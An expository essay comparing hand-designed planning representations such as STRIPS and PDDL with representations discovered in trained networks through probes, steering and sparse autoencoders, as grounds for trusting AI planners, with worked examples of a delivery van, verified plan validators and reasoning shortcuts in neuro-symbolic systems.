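# Designed semantics and discovered representations as grounds for trusting an AI planner

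## Planners, representations and two sources of meaning

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how to choose sequences of actions to reach a goal. A planner is a system that chooses actions by working out where sequences of them would lead. Navigation programs that compare routes before recommending one and chess programs that look several moves ahead are both planners.

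Researchers build planners in two ways. The older way is to write facts and rules in a language whose meaning people fix in advance, then run a search program over them. The newer way is to train a neural network, by example or by reward, until it acts well. Any planning then happens within the network's learned numbers, and researchers who want to know how it works have to find the parts and label them after training. Many people feel that the older kind of planner deserves more trust because somebody decided what each part would mean. Whether they are right depends on what it takes for a part to have meaning.

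### The parts of a planner

A textbook planner has five parts. The *state* describes how things stand at one moment, such as where a van is and which parcels it carries. The *actions* are the things the system can do. The *world model* is a function f that gives the next state from the current state and an action, sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ). The *goal* specifies which states count as success, usually along with a quantity to minimize, such as driving time. The *search* tries out action sequences on the world model and picks one, aiming to get from the present state s₀ to a goal state with the smallest total of that quantity.

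People can write all five parts, or training can supply some of them. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes planners whose world model is a trained network. Such a planner simulates candidate action sequences in the model, a set number of steps ahead, and uses search or optimisation to pick a promising one. The model's states are often *latent*, meaning they are lists of numbers inside the network that no person wrote.

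In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The network has no separate world model, so they could not define planning as search over an explicit model. They counted an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. On that definition, the parts of a planner are functions the system must perform, and none of them has to correspond to a single region of the network.

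### A delivery planner in two versions

In an invented example, a firm's planner sends a van across a river. The bridge route takes 7 minutes and the ring road takes 11, but the city occasionally closes the bridge.

Version A searches a hand-written map. The map lists the roads with their times and has a true-or-false entry, `bridge_closed`. When the entry is false, the search compares 7 with 11 and returns the bridge. When it is true, the search excludes the bridge, which leaves the ring road.

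Version B is a neural network that the firm trained end to end, adjusting everything between the incoming data (traffic feeds, weather, time of day) and the outgoing route, and rewarding only fast delivery. Nobody put in an entry for the bridge. The network's internal activity at any moment is a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. After training, an engineer records this activity on several hundred mornings and uses a small classifier, called a probe, to find a direction in the space that tracks closures. The activity lies far along that direction when the bridge is shut and near zero when it is open, so the engineer labels the direction "bridge closed".

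Both versions now contain something with the same label, and on an ordinary morning both send the van the same way.

### What makes an internal item a representation

Brian Cantwell Smith (1982), in *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages*, a doctoral thesis at MIT, set down what most AI researchers of the day took for granted about such items, and named it the knowledge representation hypothesis. According to the hypothesis, any mechanical process that behaves intelligently has structural ingredients that meet two conditions:

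- (a) outside observers naturally read the ingredients as a statement of what the process knows about the world;
- (b) whatever anybody reads into them, the ingredients play "a formal but causal and essential role" in producing the behaviour that shows the knowledge.

Smith's example was a process that knows dinosaurs were warm-blooded. It should contain an item that we would read as that fact, and this item should cause the process to answer questions about dinosaur habitats the way it does.

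"Formal" here means that the machinery responds to the shape of an item and never to its meaning, so Version A would run exactly as before if a programmer renamed `bridge_closed` to `x17` everywhere in the code. The essay *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* makes the same point about a small causal diagram in which rain and a sprinkler wet a pavement. Replacing the words with random strings leaves the mathematics unchanged. Condition (a) therefore depends partly on the people looking at the machine, unlike condition (b), which is a fact about the machine itself.

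Smith saw no reason to accept the strong version of the hypothesis, that knowing requires representations, and was sceptical even of the weak version, that somebody could build a knower out of them. His doubts hardly affect its usefulness for judging planners, because one can check whether a particular item in a particular machine meets the two conditions without holding any view about intelligence in general.

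Most of the later work concerns the gap between the conditions. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) sorts scientists' uses of the word "representation" into three levels. At the most permissive level, a state represents anything it carries information about, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. At the second, the information must also bear on the system's goals or come in a format that some later stage could use. At the third, the system must actually use the information, which researchers usually establish by changing the state and watching the behaviour. The paper does not rank the levels, since each suits a different kind of research. Trust depends on the third level, though, because a state can carry the right information in a convenient format and still have no effect on what the system does.

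The standard measure of how much an item R reveals about a fact Z is their mutual information, I(R; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | R), which is the uncertainty about Z minus the uncertainty that remains once R is known. If the city shuts the bridge on one morning in ten, the uncertainty about closures is about 0.47 bits. A direction in Version B that tracked closures perfectly would carry all 0.47 bits, even if nothing later in the network depended on it.

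Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four conditions that together suffice for a state to represent a feature. The state carries information about the feature; the system can exploit that information; exploiting it makes possible behaviour towards the feature that holds up under small disturbances; and the state is a working part of the mechanism behind that behaviour. Yetman illustrates this with a map of Toronto. Someone who can only use the map to mop up milk is not exploiting its information about the streets. The map also carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it, but it does not represent the ink, because nothing the owner does has to do with ink.

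In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) adds a criterion to information and use that matters a good deal for safety, which is that the item must be able to be wrong. If `bridge_closed` is still false after the barrier has come down, the van drives to the barrier, and the incorrect entry explains why. A correlation alone doesn't provide such an explanation. Suppose the direction in Version B also rises on mornings when the river floods but the bridge stays open. One could call that an error about the bridge, or decide that the direction stood for "closure or flood" all along. The correlation doesn't settle which, but knowing how the rest of the network uses the direction would help.

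None of this guarantees *grounding*, the link between an internal symbol or pattern and the thing in the world it is supposed to stand for. For example, an entry can appear to describe one bridge and determine the planner's choice of route, even though its value comes from a sensor on a different bridge.

### Designed, discovered and mixed

A component has *designed semantics* when its builder specifies what it means before it runs and makes it follow that specification. The entry in Version A is a simple example. Planning languages such as PDDL, a standard notation since 1998, provide richer examples. *Target Languages (vs. Inductive Biases) for Learning to Act and Plan* (Geffner, 2021) uses such a language for a small domain in which an agent on a grid collects objects. The preconditions of the action "pick" are that the object and the agent are in the same cell and the agent's hand is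 empty. Its effects are that the agent holds the object, the object is no longer in the cell, and the hand is no longer empty. Anyone who has learned the notation can work out the next state by hand.

A *discovered representation* is a pattern inside a trained network that researchers find after training and then label with a meaning, like the direction in Version B. While a designer starts with the reading, condition (a), and builds a mechanism to fit it, these researchers start with a mechanism that already works and look for a reading that fits. They may find several readings, or none.

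Many current systems mix the two approaches. In a *named learned module*, the builder chooses the name and position, and training produces the contents. RP1, from *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), has one learned module, the world model, to predict the consequences of actions and another to improve the plan. At each step, RP1 runs its current plan through the world model, scores the predicted outcome, and passes the score and its gradient (how the score would change if the actions changed slightly) to the module that revises the plan. Its wiring diagram is about as easy to read as Version A's, but the contents of its modules are as opaque as Version B's. A module's name also guarantees little about what it learns, since it can learn the wrong meaning and still answer everything correctly in training, a failure called a reasoning shortcut.

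Descriptions with designed semantics can be learned from data as well as written by hand. Geffner proposes learning them in a language whose semantics people have already fixed, for instance by finding the simplest set of action descriptions that reproduces the observed pattern of states and transitions. The data then determine which preconditions there are, but the language's design settles what a precondition does. One therefore has to ask who fixed the meaning of each item, and sometimes of different aspects of the same item.

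### Probes, steering and sparse autoencoders

One of the tools researchers use to find and test discovered representations is a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read a property off a network's internal activity. A linear probe gives each possible answer k a score wₖ · g, where g is the activity and wₖ is a direction given by a list of learned weights. Bush and colleagues trained probes to read, for each square of the Sokoban board, which way the agent would later push a box off it, if at all. Each probe had only 160 parameters and did far better than a similar probe given the board instead of the network's activity. This is good evidence that the information was already in the network rather than computed by the probe.

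*Steering* means adding a chosen direction to the activity while the network runs, so that g becomes g + wₖ. It is a natural test of condition (b). Bush and colleagues tried it on 200 levels where the route was the agent's own path and 200 where it was the path of a box. Each level had a short route and a long one, and they added directions that should make the agent take the long one. Steering the network's third layer worked 98.8% of the time for the agent's path and 80.6% for the box's. Random directions of similar size worked 27.8% and 4.1% of the time. This experiment is the nearest real counterpart to Version B, and it is strong evidence that the discovered plan drives behaviour. However, steering still failed about one time in five for boxes, on levels designed for the test.

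A probe finds only what somebody thought to look for, while a *sparse autoencoder* does not require choosing the features in advance. Single neurons are hard to label because one neuron often responds to unrelated things. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) attributes this mainly to networks representing more features than they have dimensions. The autoencoder maps the activity x to a much longer list of features, f(x) = σ(Wx + b), of which only a few are active at once, and people or other models then label the features. A label may describe when a feature is active without describing what it causes, a danger that *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) names in its subtitle. Condition (a) would then hold without condition (b). Newer methods, such as natural language autoencoders, turn activity directly into sentences.

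### Warranted trust

In the sense that matters for safety, trust in a planner is warranted reliance on it for a stated use. Both qualifications, "warranted" and "for a stated use", come from *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020). In their account, a person always trusts an AI system with respect to some contract, which should be explicit, and accepts a risk in doing so. For the van, the contract might be "when the bridge is shut, take the ring road". The trust is warranted if the system's ability to keep the contract causes it, so that damaging the ability would reduce the trust. In one of their examples, a user trusts a model because of its polished interface. This trust is unwarranted because it would stay the same if the model's predictions got worse but the interface didn't change.

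A label, like a polished interface, can inspire trust regardless of how the program works. A dispatcher might trust Version A because the screen shows an entry called `bridge_closed`. If the entry were disconnected from the search but the screen stayed the same, the dispatcher would feel just as confident. That trust is unwarranted even while the program works, because it doesn't depend on whether the search uses the entry.

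Jacovi and colleagues also separate trust based on a system's test record from trust based on understanding its reasoning. Either version of the planner can build up a test record, so the dispute is over what knowledge of the parts adds. That knowledge could be held to three requirements. First, the labelled parts should let a person predict what the planner will do, including in untried situations. Second, an edit to a labelled part should come with a guarantee, proved or bounded over a stated set of situations, of what it will and won't change. Third, the labels should cover everything important in both the computation behind the decisions and the part of the world the decisions concern.

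Smith's conditions only partly ensure these. A part with a causal role may have side effects that nobody has bounded. In Version B, the "bridge closed" direction could meet both conditions while a second, unlabelled direction overrides it on icy mornings. Version A may have no entry for ice.

If only designed parts can meet the requirements, safety is a reason to build planners from them and accept any resulting loss in performance. If discovered representations can meet them too, developers may train whatever works best and inspect it afterwards. The essay *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* relies on inspection. It argues that being able to read and edit an advanced system's world model perfectly would be enough to make the system safe, even if its goals and plans remained opaque. Developers could keep only the world model and perhaps write a new search program to run over it,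 which would turn Version B into something like Version A. The essay concedes that factual edits to language models have failed to spread to related facts, which they should do if a model keeps its knowledge in one place.

Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, is much less hopeful. In a simple regression, nearly every variable stands for something in the world. Duede finds no good general reason to believe that the units and weights of a deep network do the same, and warns that interpretations that assume they do are likely to be spurious. The Sokoban agent counts against any sweeping form of this view, since activity at each position in its network corresponds to a square of the board. But Duede's claim is about what one may assume in general, and a network that its builders laid out on the same 8-by-8 grid as the puzzle is close to the easiest case for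 interpretation.

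## Designed semantics: what the builder fixes and what stays open

When a programmer adds an entry called `bridge_closed` to a map, there are three parts of its meaning to settle, and one can be settled without the others. *Formal meaning* is what the entry implies inside the model. In Version A, the delivery planner with the hand-written map, a true entry implies that no permitted route uses the bridge. *Causal role* is which pieces of code read the entry and what they change as a result. *Grounding*, for this entry, means being true on exactly the mornings when the bridge is shut.

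A builder can fix formal meaning by choosing a language and writing down its rules. Causal role takes more work, because a program has to follow those rules and programs have bugs, but everything relevant to it is inside the computer, where people can test it and sometimes prove things about it. The builder can't fix grounding by writing rules, because it depends on the city's closure reports, the sensor on the barrier and whoever connected them to the map.

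### One action, written out

The usual notation for actions comes from STRIPS, a planner that researchers at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) built around 1970, and PDDL still uses the same idea. Each action has a precondition, like Geffner's "pick", and STRIPS sorts its effects into an add list of facts that become true and a delete list of facts that become false. For the van:

```
drive(V, R, X, Y)
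  precondition:  at(V, X), joins(R, X, Y), not closed(R)
  add:           at(V, Y)
  delete:        at(V, X)
```

The capital letters are placeholders. Replacing them with `van`, `bridge`, `depot` and `shop` gives one particular action, in which the van crosses the bridge from the depot to the shop. The van can do this if it is at the depot and the bridge joins the two places and isn't closed. Afterwards the van is at the shop and no longer at the depot. The example also needs an action `unload(P, V, X)`, which requires parcel P to be aboard V and V to be at X. Unloading adds `delivered(P, X)` and deletes `aboard(P, V)`.

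A state is a set of simple facts, called *atoms*. One ordinary morning starts like this:

s₀ = {at(van, depot), aboard(parcel, van), joins(bridge, depot, shop), joins(ring, depot, shop)}

Nothing in s₀ mentions closures. Under the *closed-world assumption*, which is part of the language, any atom missing from the list is false, so `not closed(bridge)` holds and the van may cross. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, wrote these rules out for a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. In their version, an action with lists add and del turns the state s into

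s′ = (s − del) ∪ add

The deletions come first, so an atom on both lists ends up true. Driving over the bridge removes `at(van, depot)` from s₀, adds `at(van, shop)` and leaves the other three atoms unchanged.

The rules are clear enough that two people who know them can't disagree about s′. But the rules also commit the builder to things the builder may never have considered. In this language, any atom missing from the state counts as false. If the city's closure feed goes down overnight, the state has no `closed(bridge)` atom, so the planner treats the bridge as open.

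The rules also don't catch a badly described action. If the builder forgets the delete list, the van is at both the depot and the shop after the drive, and the rules allow that set of atoms. Foo, Peppas and Zhang, in *Action Invariants and System Constraints in STRIPS*, discuss the same mistake with toy blocks, where a block ends up both on the table and on another block. They propose extracting laws from the lists, on the theory that what an action adds shouldn't coexist with what it deletes. For `drive` this gives the sensible law that a van is never in two places. For moving a block it gives nine candidates. One of these, read as a general law, would forbid two blocks from both having nothing on top of them. Two blocks are uncovered in the paper's starting state, so someone who knows about blocks has to reject that law.

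### Checking a plan

A *plan validator* is a program that checks whether a proposed plan solves a planning problem. Suppose the goal is `delivered(parcel, shop)` and the plan is to drive over the bridge and unload. The validator starts at s₀ and looks up the precondition of `drive`. The precondition holds because the van is at the depot, the bridge joins the depot to the shop, and `closed(bridge)` is absent, so the validator computes s₁. In s₁ the van is at the shop with the parcel aboard, so the precondition of `unload` holds too. The resulting state s₂ contains the goal, so the plan passes.

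A plan α₁, …, αₙ is valid if there are states s₀, …, sₙ such that each sᵢ₋₁ satisfies the precondition of αᵢ, each sᵢ is the result of applying αᵢ to sᵢ₋₁, and sₙ satisfies the goal. If s₀ contains `closed(bridge)`, the validator stops at the first action of the plan that crosses the bridge and reports an unsatisfied precondition. The plan that takes the ring road is valid whether the bridge is open or closed. A valid plan isn't necessarily the best one, and when the bridge is open, the validator accepts both the 11-minute plan and the 7-minute plan.

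The validator checks a plan the same way however the plan was produced, so a firm could let a planner that nobody understands propose routes and reject any that fail the check. The firm would then be relying on the validator, which is also a program whose causal role has to be right.

VAL, a widely used plan validator, contains many optimisations for speed, and Abdulaziz and Lammich found that it sometimes accepted wrong plans because it confused distinct atoms. A precondition P(OA, OB) could pass because the state contained P(O, AOB), since both pairs of names spell OAOB when run together. VAL also crashed on 111 problems from past planning competitions and sometimes rejected good plans containing an action with no precondition. INVAL, a slower validator whose author meant its code to stay close to the official semantics, could run forever if a problem's types referred to each other in a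 circle. The competition problems didn't expose the confusion between atoms, so a builder could have had the formal meaning right, tested the validator on hundreds of standard problems and still had a program that accepted invalid plans.

Abdulaziz and Lammich's remedy was to state the semantics briefly and prove that a fast program follows it. Their definition of a valid plan takes 50 lines, against 224 in VAL and 163 in INVAL, though the validators support different features, so the comparison is rough. They then proved that their validator accepts a plan if and only if the problem is well formed and the plan is valid. The validator ran about as fast as VAL on the competition problems. The proof doesn't cover the parser that reads the problem file or the interface that displays the answer, so users still have to trust those, along with the theorem prover.

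If a planner wrongly reports that no route exists, a dispatcher has no plan to validate. Many planners translate a planning problem into a large logical formula that is satisfiable exactly when a plan of a given length exists, then pass it to a program called a SAT solver. Abdulaziz and Kurz (2020), in *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning*, proved such a translation correct and used it to test a leading planner. The planner sometimes reported that no plan of a certain length existed when one did. Here too, proof can rule out errors that testing missed. Designed modules can have the guarantee about causal role that people associate with them, but only if someone proves it.

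### STRIPS before it had a settled meaning

The formal meaning of STRIPS was not secure for well over a decade. *STRIPS, a retrospective* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1993) recounts how its two designers built the planner for Shakey, a wheeled robot that pushed boxes between rooms. A colleague had already tried planning in pure logic and run into the *frame problem*. A logical description of an action has to cover what the action leaves unchanged as well as what it changes, and an action leaves almost everything unchanged. Driving a van, for example, doesn't change the colour of the shop. Fikes and Nilsson avoided the problem by assuming that an action affects only what its add and delete lists mention. They later called this solution "vague and flawed", and it took the work of the logician Vladimir Lifschitz to give it a satisfactory semantics.

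STRIPS allowed a state to contain any logical sentences, not just atoms, and used a theorem prover to work out what followed from them. As a result, adding a true sentence to the initial state could make the planner unreliable. Suppose an engineer adds the true sentence "the van is not at the shop" to s₀. The van then drives to the shop, which adds `at(van, shop)`, but nobody put the engineer's sentence on the action's delete list, so the state now contains both. The theorem prover can derive anything from this contradiction, including that the bridge is open.

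In *Formalization of STRIPS in Situation Calculus* (1985), McCarthy credits Lifschitz with noticing this instability and calls it a defect of STRIPS. McCarthy was trying to write the system as a single axiom. Under this axiom, if an action's precondition holds, the database afterward contains the sentences the action added and any earlier sentences it didn't delete. McCarthy wrote that it "isn't entirely clear" whether the axiom captured the full system.

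Lifschitz's paper "On the Semantics of STRIPS" (1987) supplied the missing condition. The idea is to compare an action's description with a function f that gives the state the action really leads to, where a state is now a complete assignment of true or false to every atom. Abdulaziz and Lammich put an extended version into their theorem prover. In that version, a description is *sound* for f if, whenever the precondition is true in a state s, the action is possible there and the new state s′ = f(s) meets four conditions:

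- an atom that was true in s and is not on the delete list is still true in s′;
- an atom that was false in s and is not on the add list is still false in s′;
- every atom on the add list is true in s′;
- every atom on the delete list, unless it is also on the add list, is false in s′.

The conditions about unlisted atoms make the old assumption checkable. This version allows only atoms in a state, so the engineer's sentence can no longer do harm.

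If the initial description is true and every action's description is sound, then anyone can carry out any plan the rules accept, one action after another, and the final description will be true of the final state. *Theory Lifschitz_Consistency*, the machine-checked proof that goes with the validator, establishes this by induction on the length of the plan. The result covers all such plans, including ones nobody has tried, and is the kind one would hope for from designed semantics.

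Much depends on f, however. For PDDL, the proof constructs f from the actions' own add and delete lists, which makes every well-formed action sound. This shows that the semantics is consistent, which was worth establishing given the history, but it doesn't show that f matches what happens on a real road. If the real van sometimes stalls on the bridge, the description of `drive` is unsound for that van. The theorem remains true because it applies only to sound descriptions.

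Fikes and Nilsson ran into this gap as soon as they connected STRIPS to the robot Shakey, which often ended up in a different state from the one the planner predicted. They wrote an execution monitor that computed a *kernel* for each stage of a plan, meaning the facts that had to hold for the rest of the plan to succeed. After the drive, for example, the kernel would be that the van is at the shop with the parcel aboard. The monitor checked the kernels from the goal backwards and resumed the plan at the first true one, so it could skip a step that had become unnecessary or repeat one that had failed. If no kernel was true, it called the planner again. It could therefore recover if the parcel fell off on the bridge. But the monitor assumed that the robot's sensor readings were correct, so it would have missed the loss if a sensor kept reporting the parcel aboard.

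### How much work the names do

Even if the rules don't ground a symbol, a name like `closed(bridge)` can make it look as if it is about a bridge. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) attacked AI researchers' habit of giving parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND or GOAL. *wishful mnemonics* (2023) quotes a passage saying that a researcher who does this is "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question" and is the person most likely to be fooled. McDermott's test was to rename the part G0034 and see whether the researcher could still convince anybody that it does some part of understanding.

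Here is the van's action after the test:

```
G1(V, R, X, Y)
  precondition:  G2(V, X), G3(R, X, Y), not G4(R)
  add:           G2(V, Y)
  delete:        G2(V, X)
```

A stranger could still work out from this that the action moves V's G2 link from X to Y, needs an R that connects the two, and can't use any R with the property G4. Neither this action nor `unload` changes G4, so the planner can only work around it. Given a starting state in the same code, the stranger could also say which plans are valid. But the same lines could equally describe a hospital that moves patients between wards along corridors, some of which are quarantined. The renaming preserves the symbols' formal meaning and causal role but removes the bridge to the things they stand for.

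John Wentworth's essay *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* argues that interpretability consists entirely of connecting what's inside a model to what's outside it. To check either a node that a programmer has labelled "tree" or a neuron that seems to respond to trees, you have to ignore any label and find out what the thing actually tracks. Wentworth argues that nobody is better at doing this for the node than for the neuron. The essay even suggests that deep learning's success may be lucky, because the lack of labels at least makes it easier to see how little the builders know.

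This point is hard to fault when applied to names but too strong when applied to whole systems, though some objections to it are better than others.

One objection, in a reply beneath the essay, is about size. Suppose a hand-built model needs M unlabelled parameters to do a job and a deep network needs N. If M is 5 and N is 5,000, the hand-built model is easier to understand even without labels. If M is a trillion and N is a quadrillion, nobody will understand either. The argument works for small systems like Version A, but it applies equally to a trained model with five parameters. How large a hand-built model can usefully get is a separate question.

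A person's labelling mistake also seems easier to fix than one that came out of an opaque training process. If `closed(bridge)` takes its value from a sensor on the wrong bridge, an engineer can find the line of code that reads the sensor and change it. Version B, the trained network, has no such line. If the value along its "bridge closed" direction also rises during floods, the engineer can retrain the network but can't be sure where the direction will be afterwards or what else will have changed. Version A's builder also said what the entry was for, which settles what counts as a mistake. The objection therefore succeeds for repair, but it is weaker for detection, because someone has to notice that the entry is wrong before they can look for the line.

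A better objection is that a specification constrains how a program uses a symbol, whatever anyone calls it. If researchers found that a trained network was running a familiar search algorithm over a large map, that would be a major advance in understanding the network, even if they couldn't read the map's entries. Version A's builder has this kind of knowledge from the start. G4 blocks roads and does nothing else, and only a bug could make it affect how the van unloads.

 

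Wentworth's definition leaves all this out because it counts only the link to the world as interpretability. The constraint on use is still useful in itself to someone deciding whether to rely on a planner.

The remaining issue is grounding, where the comparison depends on how a symbol gets its value. The "season" in a causal diagram may come from a calendar, and `closed(bridge)` may come from a city register that an auditor can read. The name proves nothing, but it documents a short path that someone can check, which neurons lack. A "tree" node that gets its value from a camera needs a recogniser to interpret the pixels. That recogniser is now almost certainly a trained network, so checking the node means checking the network. Wentworth's claim therefore holds for whatever a planner has to perceive, but not for much of what it can look up. It also applies to programs such as MuZero, a game-playing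 system whose builders named the modules and let training determine their contents.

### The moonrise false alarm

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland indicated that a large number of Soviet missiles were heading for the United States. The people who met to assess the threat didn't believe it. The system was new, tensions were not especially high, and the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, was in New York. The station's radar signals were reflecting off the rising moon, which the designers hadn't foreseen.

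Smith, whose two conditions define an internal representation, argues in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) that a proof that the software was correct would not have prevented the alarm. A proof of correctness relates a program to a specification. The specification describes the behaviour people want, and the program describes how to produce it, but both depend on the same model of the world, which leaves out nearly everything. If the model omits the moon, so does the specification, and the program can still be proved correct. Smith complained that computer science had a precise theory of how programs relate to models but none of how models relate to the world.

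For this reason Smith wanted to replace the word "correctness" with "relative consistency". Suppose a specification asks for numbers A and B whose product is C. Somebody writes a program, proves that it meets the specification and gives it 14, expecting 2 and 7. It returns 1 and 14. If they change the specification to rule out 1, the program may return −1 and −14. Smith grants that trying to construct a proof often exposes such muddles, because it forces people to spell out their model. The moon was a harder case, because people had left it out by not thinking of it rather than through careless wording.

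The van has the same weakness. The firm could prove that Version A always returns the fastest route that avoids every road listed as closed, and the theorem would still be true if the closure feed failed and the van was routed to a closed road.

Part of Smith's essay is out of date. In 1985, proofs could handle programs of a few hundred lines, and Smith thought the size of military software was a serious obstacle. Researchers have since verified a C compiler and the core of an operating system, which Abdulaziz and Lammich cite as precedents. But these longer proofs still only show that a program meets its specification, and the specification may not fit the world. Simulation doesn't help much with this problem either, because a simulation of a radar station includes the moon only if a programmer adds it.

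Smith uses the example of ordering a refrigerator by specification alone to show why the designers could not simply have been more thorough. The refrigerator must keep its contents between 3 and 6 degrees and use no more than 200 watts. It also mustn't weigh more than a ton or fling projectiles across the kitchen when the door opens, but no buyer would think to write that down. And a customer who puts a running toaster inside can complain that the temperature is out of range, so the specification is both too loose and too strict. *The Moonrise Problem*, a later essay on the case, argues that a specification is not much likelier to be right than the program, because engineers who forget the moon in one will forget it in the other. The essay is right about things nobody has thought of, but it seems a little too pessimistic about ordinary slips. Abdulaziz and Lammich state the effect of an action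 in three lines where VAL takes 75, and three lines are easier to review.

How much this matters depends on the subject. Smith borrows the idea of a "systematic domain", one where people have already defined the relevant objects and properties in a regular way, and gives warehouse inventories as an example. Roads and closures are fairly systematic, but detecting the start of a war isn't. Smith also points out that people mostly accept programs because they have worked tolerably well for some time where they are meant to work. A firm could run Version A alongside its human dispatchers for a couple of winters and learn things about its closure list that it couldn't learn from a proof, but nobody can try out a missile-defence system this way.

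*The Moonrise Problem* nevertheless holds that a proof could in principle apply to the real world, and it sketches what one would need. The sketch starts from a learned model, which is surprising given the case for designed parts. The essay assumes a future system that predicts raw data of all kinds (satellite pictures, radar, newspaper headlines) and continues to predict well in unfamiliar conditions. That system should contain a variable that stands for "a nuclear exchange has begun". One would then have to prove that this variable belongs to a real pattern, one that any better model would have to agree with wherever the pattern had predicted correctly, and that a wide range of systems, ideally including human brains, would represent it separately from everything else. Neither proof exists, and the argument depends heavily on the assumption about unfamiliar conditions. Even with both proofs,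 the human concept might stop fitting the world, as "car" and "truck" would if manufacturers started selling every kind of vehicle in between.

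## Learned modules that carry the builder's labels

Suppose the delivery firm now wants its van to drive itself. The planner can look up a closed bridge in a city register, but no register lists the people crossing in front of the van, so a camera and a trained network have to detect them. The firm could still write the traffic rules by hand, in a form people can read. It would train the network to output a few named facts about each image, and the rules would turn those facts into a decision.

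Researchers call this kind of system a *neuro-symbolic predictor*. The named facts are its *concepts*, and the network that reports them is its *concept extractor*. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, an overview of the subject, explain the main problem with such systems using one traffic rule:

stop if and only if `red_light` or `pedestrian`

The builder has chosen the rule's meaning, the names of its two concepts, and where each appears in the rule. But training determines when each concept activates, usually from correct decisions alone, because labeling every light and pedestrian in every image is expensive.

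### Why correct decisions don't settle the meanings

Many of these systems calculate the probability of a decision by adding the probabilities of all the concept combinations that lead to it. Suppose that, for one image, the extractor gives `red_light` a probability of 0.9 and `pedestrian` 0.2, treating the two as independent. The van may go only if both are false, which has probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the probability of stopping is 0.92. If the correct decision was to stop, training adjusts the network to raise this probability toward 1.

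Swapping the two outputs, so that `red_light` gets 0.2 and `pedestrian` gets 0.9, leaves the probability of stopping at 0.92. The training signal is just as good, whether the image shows a light or a child. The builder could therefore apply McDermott's test and rename both outputs without changing anything about the training.

A reasoning shortcut is an extractor that fits the correct decisions as well as any extractor could, but whose concepts don't match the scene. For example, `red_light` might come on for both red lights and pedestrians, while `pedestrian` never comes on. The van would stop whenever it should, but if somebody asked why it had stopped for a child, it would report a red light.

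### Twenty-seven ways to be right

The shortcuts for this rule can be counted by hand. A scene contains only a red light, only a pedestrian, both, or neither. A *deterministic assignment* α is a table that lists the one combination the extractor outputs for each of these four true combinations. Each true combination has four possible outputs, so there are 4⁴ = 256 tables.

Let β be the traffic rule, which turns a combination into "stop" or "go". A table always gives the correct decision if β(α(g)) = β(g) for each true combination g.

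- If the scene contains neither hazard, the correct decision is to go. Only the report "neither" leads to that decision, so there is 1 choice.
- If it contains a red light, a pedestrian or both, the correct decision is to stop. Three reports lead to that decision, so there are 3 choices for each of the three combinations.

Therefore, 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 tables always give the correct decision: the intended table and 26 shortcuts. In general, as Marconato and colleagues note, M combinations that lead to the same answer multiply the count by Mᴹ, so the number grows very quickly with richer rules. Mixtures of these tables, in which the extractor splits its probability between several reports, can also give every correct decision.

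More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the count already assumes that all four combinations appear in training. What does help is restricting what the extractor can look at. Suppose it has to read `red_light` only from the traffic light and `pedestrian` only from the place where a person might be. The table then splits into two functions, α(r, p) = (a(r), b(p)), where r and p are 1 if the hazard is present and 0 if it isn't. There are only 16 such tables, and the scenes eliminate them quickly:

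- The empty scene requires a(0) = 0 and b(0) = 0, since any other report would stop the van.
- The scene with only a red light requires a(1) = 1, because b(0) = 0 can't stop the van.
- The scene with only a pedestrian requires b(1) = 1 for the same reason.

That leaves only the intended table. But the last step needed an example with a pedestrian and no red light. If every pedestrian in the training data were crossing at a red light, b(1) could be 0, and an extractor that couldn't detect pedestrians would still give the correct decision on every training example. The light and the person also have to be located before the extractor can process them separately. On real street scenes, another trained network usually does this, and it makes mistakes too.

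### When the rule changes

The shortcuts do no harm as long as the van only follows the rule it trained on. Its decisions are correct, and they obey the rule. The trouble starts when somebody reuses the concepts, which is one of the main reasons to have named them. Suppose the firm sells its extractor to an ambulance service, whose rule is that in an emergency the vehicle stops only for pedestrians. With the shortcut that calls every hazard a red light, the ambulance behaves as follows:

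| In the scene | Extractor reports | Ordinary rule | Emergency rule | Correct in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | neither | go | go | go |
| red light | red light | stop | go | go |
| pedestrian | red light | stop | **go** | stop |
| both | red light | stop | **go** | stop |

The new rule is right and the program applies it correctly, but the ambulance drives at people. Of the 27 tables that were perfect under the old rule, only 4 are also perfect under the new one. (A scene with only a red light must now produce exactly that report, and each of the two scenes with a pedestrian can produce either of the two reports that include one.)

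A proof about the program can go wrong in the same way. An engineer might prove that the van always stops when `pedestrian` is true, but the proof is about the extractor's output of that name, which is never true with this shortcut. Unlike the specification for the radar station at Thule, which left out the moon, this one does mention pedestrians, but the program still has no concept of them.

### How often training finds a shortcut

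The count shows that shortcuts are possible, but not whether networks learn them in training. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* by training networks to add two handwritten digits. They supplied the rule of addition and included every pair of digits in the data. They used three methods of combining a network with a rule, and for each method kept 30 networks that fitted the data almost perfectly. Depending on the method, between 83% and 100% of these networks had learned a shortcut. No networks learned one when they had to read each digit separately.

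They then trained networks on only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, 8 with two even digits and 8 with two odd ones. The networks still read the digits separately, but this time that wasn't enough for them to identify the digits correctly. Their F1 scores, which penalise both missed and false detections and have a maximum of 100, were between 85 and 99 for the sums and less than 1 for the digits.

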